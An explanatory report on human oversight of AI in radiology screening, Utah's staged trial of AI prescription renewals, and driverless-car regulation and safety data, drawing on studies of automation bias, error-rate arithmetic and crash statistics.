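Suppose a doctor corrects 40% of the AI's errors but changes 2% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, she corrects 4 errors in every 100 cases and introduces 1.8, so the error rate falls from 10% to 7.8%. If the vendor then improves the AI until it is wrong in only 2% of cases, the same doctor, working just as carefully, corrects 0.8 errors in every 100 cases and introduces 1.96, so the error rate rises from 2% to about 3.2%. Her review adds more errors than it removes once the AI's error rate falls below about 5%.

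This counts all errors as equal, but in screening a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary recall. A reviewer who is allowed to add suspicions but not dismiss the AI's can't cause a missed cancer by overruling it, though she can still cause many false alarms.

Experiments have found that radiologists can rely on AI too much or too little. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 45%, so experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but didn't eliminate it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal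 and colleagues studied readings of chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight.

Radiologists sometimes trust AI too much and sometimes too little. Reviewers need to know which readings to distrust, and they can't learn this from general advice to be more or less sceptical.

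### Vigilance and loss of skill

Dratsch and colleagues studied *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists some related tendencies. People are more likely to agree with an answer they have seen before forming their own, and they pay less attention to a system that has worked well so far.

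That last tendency gets worse as errors become rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30%. People who almost never find anything give up each search sooner, need more convincing that an odd shape is worth reporting, and get little practice or feedback. Safety drivers, who sit behind the wheel of self-driving cars to take over if needed, have the same problem.

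In the formula, *c* falls as *e* falls. A regulator who measures the share of errors reviewers catch today, and assumes it will stay the same when the AI is ten times better, will overestimate how many errors they will catch.

AI triage makes cancers even rarer among the mammograms it scores low. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of the program used in MASAI on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. Suppose 100,000 women are screened, 600 of them have a cancer that a radiologist would find, and a tenth of all mammograms get the top score. With the newer version, 561 of the cancers are among the 10,000 top-scoring mammograms, or about one in 18. The other 39 are among the remaining 90,000, or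 about one in 2,300. It's hard to imagine anyone staying alert through those 90,000, especially with a low score displayed next to each image.

Doctors who work with AI may also lose some of their own skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors there still did some colonoscopies without the AI. In those examinations, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced.

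The drop is worrying because the doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study compared two periods and did not randomize anyone, so differences in the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop. The AI does help while it's switched on, and *Augmentation or erosion?* counts colonoscopy and breast screening among the uses with the strongest evidence of benefit.

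Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation". Operators get less practice as a machine does more, but they still have to step in when it fails. If a hospital keeps radiologists as a backup for its AI, it has to keep them in practice too. It could give them some scans without AI, or have them record their own opinion before seeing the AI's reading. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people through the reviewing role and adding deliberate pauses to the work. All of these take time, which reduces the saving expected from the AI.

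### What Article 14 assumes

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers much of the software that reads medical images. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

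Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. Its closest requirement is for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For scans, it requires that human oversight be possible and effective, and hospitals have some freedom in how they arrange it.

Ben Green, in a 2022 article that Wilson and colleagues quote, objects that policies like this rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people are able to oversee algorithms effectively. Knowing about automation bias does not guarantee that a person can resist it, and even a reviewer who resists it may not improve the results. Suppose an AI is right about 98% of scans and a radiologist about 90%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 11.6% of scans, and the AI will be right in 84% of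 those disagreements (9.8 of every 11.6). If the radiologist knows nothing more about the case, she should defer to the AI almost every time they disagree, and then her review changes almost nothing. If she doesn't defer, she makes the results worse. She improves them only when she can tell which disagreements are among the 16% where she is right.

Green also argues that a nominal reviewer can let an organization use a flawed system and avoid blame for the results. Wilson and colleagues point to a legal incentive for this in Europe. Some protections in EU data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a person, however little they do, can deprive the patient of those protections.

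Defenders of oversight reasonably reply that it has purposes besides improving on the AI's accuracy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists detecting breakdowns and malicious tampering, and judging whether the results are fair. A radiologist who is less accurate than the AI on ordinary scans can still notice that an image belongs to another patient, or that every scan from a new machine is being rated high risk. She may also know something the AI wasn't told, such as that the patient had an operation last year. Such failures are rare, but a single one could affect thousands of people, which Gans gives as one reason insurers are reluctant to cover fully automated diagnosis.

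But catching a failure that affects thousands of scans doesn't require someone to read every scan. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting a single report from monitoring how the system performs over many patients, which a senior radiologist or a safety officer could do from samples and records. Monitoring works better for gradual faults, since nobody reading one image at a time would notice accuracy slipping by two percentage points. The exception is an isolated error, such as the wrong patient's image, where a hospital has to weigh the value of catching it against the errors that reviewers introduce.

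The other half of the reply is that someone should be accountable to a woman whose cancer was missed, and a program can't be. This is a principled objection to having AI read images alone, but it doesn't require a radiologist to read them too, because the hospital or the manufacturer could accept liability instead. It also makes little sense to hold a radiologist responsible for hundreds of readings a day that she signs but has no realistic chance of improving. Gaube and colleagues warn about arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

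The case for requiring a human on principle is weaker for reading medical images than for judges' decisions, because whether a mammogram shows a cancer is a question of fact, and the answer usually becomes clear with time.

### Letting AI read alone

AI already reads some images without a doctor. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. A primary care clinic takes the photographs, and the program recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. Both figures exceeded targets the researchers had set in advance. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, so for them the alternative to the program was often no reading at all. The program's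 inventor, Michael Abràmoff, has argued that companies selling autonomous AI should accept liability for its mistakes.

In 2022, a program called ChestLink was certified in Europe to report on chest X-rays by itself, but only those it classifies as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reads all the others.

Some of the needed evidence exists for breast screening. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did (confidence interval 93% to 104%; *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*). The AI selected the suspicious mammograms without a radiologist, but doctors still discussed them before recalling anyone.

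The missing piece is a trial that compares AI alone with AI plus one radiologist and counts interval cancers. It would have to be very large. MASAI met its 20% limit with about 53,000 women in each group partly because the AI group happened to do better. If two methods are *equally* good, each group needs about 230 interval cancers before the confidence interval is likely to fit under that limit even half the time:

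1.96 × √(2 / 230) ≈ 0.183 ≈ ln 1.2

At MASAI's rate of roughly 1.65 interval cancers per 1,000 women, such a trial would need 140,000 women per group, or 280,000 in all. The British trial is big enough, but it is designed to test replacing only one of the two readers with AI.

Mammograms with low scores are the natural place to start. In the Norwegian example, a radiologist would have to read about 2,300 of them to find one cancer, which at a minute each would take 38 hours, or about a week's work. A health service could reasonably decide that finding a cancer early is worth a week of a radiologist's time, or that the radiologist would do more good by spending the week on patients who have found a lump and are waiting for a diagnosis. Jessie Gommers, MASAI's lead author, suggested in AJMC's *Change is Coming* that freeing radiologists for other work might shorten waiting times.

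A rule could allow this through *staged permission*, which widens step by step as a system passes set tests in use. AI might first read alone only the mammograms with the lowest scores. Radiologists would still read a random sample of these, without seeing the scores, to detect whether the program had begun to miss cancers or misread images from a new scanner. This would also keep them in practice. If the interval cancer rate stayed within a set limit, the AI could take on the next band of scores. Otherwise, the radiologists would take the work back.

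New software versions complicate this. The newer program in Norway gave its top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found, but it did no better on interval cancers, which they had missed, flagging 44.5% of them against 45.0% for the old version. Measuring only agreement with radiologists would have made the update look like a clear improvement. Each new version would therefore need testing against interval cancers from past years, much as the FDA's change control plans require a device to pass set tests before an update. Tests on old images can be done within weeks, but they can't show how a version performs on new scanners or new patients. To learn that, the programme has to wait for the next interval cancers, so it could safely expand what the AI is permitted to do only about once every two years.

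## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is already trying staged permission on a more routine task than reading mammograms. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. At first, doctors approve every renewal. If the results are good enough, they will review renewals after the AI issues them, and eventually review only a sample.

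### What the state agreed to

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily set aside state rules so that a company can test a product, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Although the title includes the word "draft", both sides signed the agreement in October 2025.

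Utah's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription within the trial's terms. It also won't discipline a doctor who is named as the prescriber but relied on the AI and never dealt with the patient. Doctronic doesn't have to keep the medical records for these patients that a telehealth provider normally would. Privacy law still applies, and patients can still sue if the AI harms them.

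The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs, including birth control and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The last exclusion is looser than it sounds, because the list includes metformin and statins even though the memo notes that a prescriber might want to see kidney test results for people on metformin and liver test results for people on statins.

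The agreement has no insurance clause, although Doctronic must have adequate financial resources and cover any claims against the state agencies involved. The company says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But its terms of service included a disclaimer that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the office proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists changes to the terms among the improvements to the trial.

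The agreement ran for 12 months from signing, so its first term ended in October 2026, about nine months after the launch. Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to a year. The state doesn't appear to have announced whether it granted one.

### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a woman in Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has run out of refills. She opens a free account on Doctronic's website, proves her identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle. The AI checks that the name on the label is hers and reads the drug and dose. It then searches Surescripts, a national prescription database, for newer prescriptions. If her doctor has since changed the dose, the system refers her to a doctor licensed in Utah.

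Otherwise, the AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, recent illnesses, other medicines and any lab tests she was due to have. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then approves the renewal or refers her to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point. An approved renewal reaches her pharmacy marked as coming from an AI, and the pharmacist can also refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

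The AI depends heavily on what the patient tells it. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that it can't measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so a patient who doesn't measure it at home may not know whether the drug is working.

### How the stages work

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
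|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A sample of 5–10% each month |

Doctronic sends the state monthly reports on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints. It must also tell the state if it learns that a renewal caused harm, and submit a final report within 30 days of the trial's end. The state can stop the trial at any time.

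These stages are meant to reduce human review only when the AI's performance justifies it. But the agreement lists what Doctronic must measure without setting any pass marks. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials promised that the AI must show "consistent safety" before stage 2 begins, but they didn't define the term. They will therefore decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results, whereas the FDA requires manufacturers to name the passing result in advance in their change control plans. One measure, the share of requests the AI approves, isn't about safety, since a more careless system would approve more. The agreement also doesn't specify what would return the trial to an earlier stage.

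The plan for stage 2 may have changed as well. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check 10% of cases in that stage, not all of them. If each patient has one renewal, this change would reduce reviews from 1,000 to 100. The head of the AI office can approve such amendments in writing.

### What 250 clean cases can show

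The 3/n limit used above for arbitration drafts also applies to Utah's renewals, and it is easy to derive. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance that doctors review *n* renewals and find no serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With no serious errors in 250 renewals, the upper limit on the serious error rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. A higher rate would have produced at least one serious error more than 95% of the time. The true rate could be far lower, but 250 renewals are too few to show that it is.

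The last column below assumes that one renewal in 10,000 causes a severe injury or a death.

| Clean cases | Upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors still possible per 100,000 renewals | Chance of seeing at least one if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 2.5% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 | 12% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 95% |

So if the AI made a fatal mistake once in 10,000 renewals, the first two stages together would probably finish without one.

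The spot checks in stage 3 wouldn't help much. In 100,000 renewals there would be about ten such mistakes. A 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time, and a 5% sample about 60% of the time. These figures assume the doctors recognize every mistake they see, but reviewers tend to overlook very rare errors.

The 250 patients are also spread over 192 drugs. If five of them take blood thinners and all five renewals are fine, the upper limit on the error rate for blood thinners is 45%. (This comes from the exact formula, because the 3/n shortcut doesn't work for such small numbers.) The cases aren't fully independent either. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, and we learn less from several renewals for one person than from the same number for different people.

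For rare, severe harms, then, it matters more which drugs are on the list and what the AI must do about known dangers. In its May memo, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it wanted the AI to ask about bleeding, recent surgery and interacting painkillers before every refill, and to refer the patient to a doctor if any answer was yes. It also wanted a doctor to see these patients after about 90 days. According to the state's slides, one drug has come off the list, presumably flecainide. Such rules rely on what doctors already know about each drug, so they can be set before an injury appears in the trial data.

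Any change to the software weakens the record further. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests because it has been too cautious. The new version would then approve requests that the old one referred to a doctor, so a clean record from the old version is little evidence that those approvals would be safe.

### Results so far

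About seven months after the launch, the trial was still in stage 1. Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months. For every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72. The reviewing doctor agreed with about 65 of these and asked for more information about the other six or seven. A second doctor reviewed those and agreed with the AI on most, leaving about two that neither doctor considered appropriate. The AI referred the remaining 28 requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in about nine of them.

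By this count, doctors found 97% of the AI's recommended renewals appropriate, but each needed approval from only one of two doctors. The 65 that the first doctor approved apparently weren't checked by a second, who might have questioned some of them. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since started an independent review.

The disagreements don't seem to have been dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the trial, states that the most serious was rated "minor-to-moderate risk" and that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. With so few patients, we would expect the same results from a very safe system and from one that seriously harmed one patient in a thousand.

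Outside security testers found that the system may be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely and that firm blocks prevent the AI from authorizing controlled drugs. The 3/n rule doesn't cover deliberate misuse, because even thousands of clean renewals for honest patients wouldn't show how the system responds to someone trying to trick it.

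### Objections from doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the trial only after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial immediately. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for years.

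The state refused, saying a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. That answers the objection to stage 1, but not the board's worry about what would happen when doctors stopped approving each renewal. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

National groups raised similar concerns. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as getting the answer. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. A representative of the Federation of State Medical Boards said its guidance covers AI that assists a clinician, not AI that acts alone, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Better results could resolve the worry about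 missed interactions, but Whyte's objection about accountability is a matter of principle.

Critics also wanted Doctronic to get each patient's full medical record, because a pharmacy database shows what drugs someone collected but not their test results or diagnoses. The office considered requiring this but decided against it, citing one estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and document why any decline.

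### What late renewals cost

The existing system harms people too. The office's memo cites estimates that link not taking medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 US deaths a year and $100–300 billion in avoidable healthcare spending. A new patient in Utah can wait weeks or months for an appointment, and someone who runs out of blood pressure pills in the meantime may have to skip doses.

The AI could prevent only some of this. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, which would be about 37,500 deaths, but that share includes people who can't afford the medicine. Others forget to take it or stop because of side effects. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits when it published its status report.

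Still, a small benefit might outweigh the harm from the AI's errors. Suppose the AI seriously harmed one patient in 10,000 and doctors would have harmed none. If one patient in 20 would otherwise have run out of medicine, the AI would do more good than harm as long as running out would have seriously harmed more than one in 500 of them. Nobody has measured these rates in Utah, and a trial that counted only the AI's errors would not provide them.

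Doctors aren't a perfect benchmark either. The office points out that busy practices often approve refills with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without asking the prescriber. But it concedes that a pharmacist may know the customer, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness.

### Federal law and the next trials

Utah can waive only its own rules, and the agreement leaves federal law in force, so federal authorities could still object. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so for now the main limits on the trial are those in the state's agreement.

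Doctronic has discussed expanding into Arizona and Wyoming, but neither state appears to have approved a trial. The law firm Hooper Lundy says Arizona, Delaware and Texas also have active sandbox programmes and may see similar disputes over who should oversee medical AI.

Utah has moved faster. It has allowed another company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs, with a doctor reviewing the first 250 requests. In October 2026 it approved three more health trials (Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). One lets an AI from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Writing an initial prescription is harder than renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen.

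Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, considers most of the drugs in the Doctronic trial low-risk but warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to many more than anyone planned. Each Utah trial has its own stages, but the state doesn't require results from one trial before starting the next. If several systems share a weakness, such as relying on patients to report their symptoms accurately, that weakness could be present in five trials before Utah has finished testing it in one.

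## Driverless cars and the human at the wheel

The harm from waiting for better AI is much easier to estimate for driving than for Utah's prescriptions. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, and human error plays a part in over 90% of crashes. If a driverless car is even slightly safer than a human driver, keeping it off the road leads to more deaths. In 2017 two researchers at RAND, a non-profit policy institute, estimated how many.

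### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared two policies. One would let people buy driverless cars once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver. The other would make people wait until the cars were 75% or 90% safer, which some would call nearly perfect.

The answer depends on how much people will drive, how quickly ordinary cars get safer, how fast driverless cars spread and improve, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) calculates deaths from the user's assumptions about these factors. Kalra and Groves stress that it does not predict the factors themselves.

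Kalra and Groves tried 500 combinations. Over 15 years, early release saved more lives in nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over 30 years, waiting led at best to about as many deaths as early release, and at worst to more than half a million additional deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out one pair of scenarios.

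| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The imperfect early cars save few of the 1.1 million lives. Suppose 37,000 people a year would die without driverless cars. If these cars cover 5% of miles and are 10% safer, they save 37,000 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 185 lives a year. Once they cover 80% of miles and are 90% safer, they save about 26,600 a year. Early release saves lives mainly because the cars become widely used and much safer sooner.

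So the result depends on how long the wait would be, which depends on whether early use speeds up improvement. If companies could make their cars nearly perfect within a few years using small test fleets, waiting would do little harm. Kalra and Groves thought this implausible, because the software improves through driving on many different roads and in many conditions. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers regulators who don't know whether they will learn more from a technology's use or from the passage of time. It recommends limiting how fast the technology can grow and adjusting the limit as evidence comes in.

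The same arithmetic supports some caution. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry, even if the car involved was relatively safe. With the figures above, a backlash that delayed everything by a year would eventually cost about 26,600 lives, as many as the early cars would save in 144 years at 185 a year. Kalra concluded that the right threshold probably lies somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded a driverless vehicle company, and says that neither he nor the company influenced the report.)

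No company had a driverless car ready to sell to the public in 2020, so nobody has tested the early-release scenario. Companies ran small fleets instead, and regulators decided how much those fleets could do without a person at the wheel.

### Rules written for a human driver

In the United States, a federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets safety standards for vehicles, and the states license drivers. This division no longer works when software does the driving. NHTSA wrote its standards when every car had a human driver, and it has since examined 81 of them to see how they could apply to automated vehicles.

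Some of the changes are easy to justify. Crash-protection standards used terms such as "driver's seat" and "steering wheel", which mean nothing in a car that has neither. In 2022 the US Department of Transportation rewrote them, but still required such cars to protect their occupants as well as ordinary cars do. In March 2026 NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* proposed dropping the gear display requirement for vehicles without manual controls. Under another proposal, described in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, vehicles that only software drives would no longer need a brake pedal. Such requirements become outdated even if the software is still imperfect, because nobody in the car is supposed to drive.

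Until the standards change, a manufacturer can ask for an exemption to sell up to 2,500 noncompliant vehicles a year. It must show NHTSA that the vehicles are as safe as compliant ones and that the exemption is in the public interest. In July 2026 the regulator cleared Amazon-owned Zoox to deploy cars without steering wheels. Funk (2026), in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, reports a limit of 2,500 cars over the next two years.

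At the start of December 2026, NHTSA had proposed changes to six standards but hadn't finalized them, according to IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said final rules would come soon. Tesla has already been carrying passengers in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or exterior mirrors. In September, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had certified the car itself without seeking an exemption. Tesla got an extension until 30 October to answer, and nothing further has emerged. Tesla has since started service in Dallas and plans to start in Miami on 10 December.

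These standards cover equipment, and none of them tests how well a car drives. NHTSA is developing its first standard for that and has begun pilot tests with several companies at intersections. The federal government may therefore stop requiring a brake pedal before it can test the software that does the braking. Morrison says the agency will rely on strong enforcement while it writes performance requirements. In the meantime, the states provide much of the protection.

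California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits in sequence. The first, available since 2014, allows testing with a trained safety driver. The second, added in 2018, allows testing with nobody at the wheel. The third allows deployment to the public. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. Utah's prescription trial grants permission in stages too, but the DMV can also limit where the cars drive.

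### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving and relied on the safety driver to step in, but the driver had been looking at her phone.

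A few months earlier, Uber had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one. It had trusted its software prematurely, removing two safeguards that the software still needed. It then relied on one person to watch for a rare failure, and people become less attentive the longer they do that task.

Uber had moved its test cars to Arizona in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. But a California permit might not have saved Herzberg, because it would still have let Uber test with one person at the wheel. Requiring a safety driver doesn't ensure that the driver is watching the road. In August 2018, the *Status Report* of IIHS, a research group funded by insurers, explored how automatic braking and better headlights might have prevented the death. It also criticized the patchwork of state laws and voluntary federal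 guidelines for leaving people unprotected.

A car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had no safety driver when it injured a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit her first and threw her into the path of the Cruise vehicle, which struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but a human driver would have known she was under the car.

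Less than eight weeks before the crash, the utilities commission had allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. It also said Cruise had not initially shown officials the footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. In 2024 Cruise admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report.

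Both crashes damaged public confidence enough to shut down the companies' driverless programmes, according to Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026), an IIHS study. Kalra had warned of this backlash, but it didn't stop the whole industry. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept expanding.

### Waymo's safety record

In September 2026 Waymo published an analysis of the 271 million miles its driverless cars had covered through June. It found that the cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, or 841 fewer over that distance. Loupia reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) that the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95% (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

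The first two figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes over the same distance (841 / 0.82), while Waymo's cars had about 185. The human figure is hard to estimate fairly because Waymo has had to report crashes to the federal government since 2021, at first including trivial contact, while people don't tell the police about roughly a third of crashes with injuries. In earlier studies, Waymo's researchers dealt with this by starting from police records and adding an estimate of unreported crashes.

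An obvious objection is that the company produced the analysis itself. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) raised the same objection to an earlier Waymo report, which claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Cruise's false report shows that the worry is reasonable.

Teoh and colleagues independently compared crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars from July 2021 to December 2024 with police-reported crashes in the same areas and years, leaving out freeways, where Waymo didn't yet run driverless cars. They removed duplicates from the federal reports, which left 977 incidents involving several companies' cars. They read the account of each, excluded events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate striking a car, and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors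 or company name. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met or might have met this test in about 50 million miles.

Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own later figure. The results varied by city.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
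|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Two crashes are too few to draw a conclusion about Austin. Waymo drove most of its miles in Phoenix, where the gap was widest, but this doesn't explain the overall result, because weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove still gives a reduction of about 67%.

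The study isn't entirely independent of Waymo, which wrote the accounts of its own crashes and supplied its mileage. But the difference in crash rates would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its mileage about threefold. Waymo also reports its rides and miles to California's utilities commission, so a false total would have to be consistent with those reports.

A more important limit is that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. That makes the 81% figure look better than it would for occupied cars, but it doesn't affect the 68% figure for all crashes. Another is that the study recorded only three crashes with cyclists. That rate is slightly above the human one, but three crashes are far too few to confirm or contradict Waymo's claim of a large improvement.

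The study also can't show whether Waymo prevents deaths, which is the outcome RAND modelled. Human drivers in these areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. Kalra and Paddock had warned in *Driving to Safety* that proving reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that test driving alone couldn't show a car was safe before its release.

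These findings bear on the assumption that most affects the results of RAND's model. Teoh and colleagues note that a 2017 study had found crash rates 64% lower for cars from Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo. By this measure, the company had improved its cars far beyond RAND's 10% threshold before it offered a public driverless service. That is some evidence that small fleets can produce large safety gains. It doesn't show that waiting for *every* company to reach that standard would do little harm, and crashes of all kinds are an imperfect guide to deaths.

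### The freeway ban of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo had earlier tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. Human drivers learn this convention from experience and from watching one another, but a driverless car has to recognize it without either.

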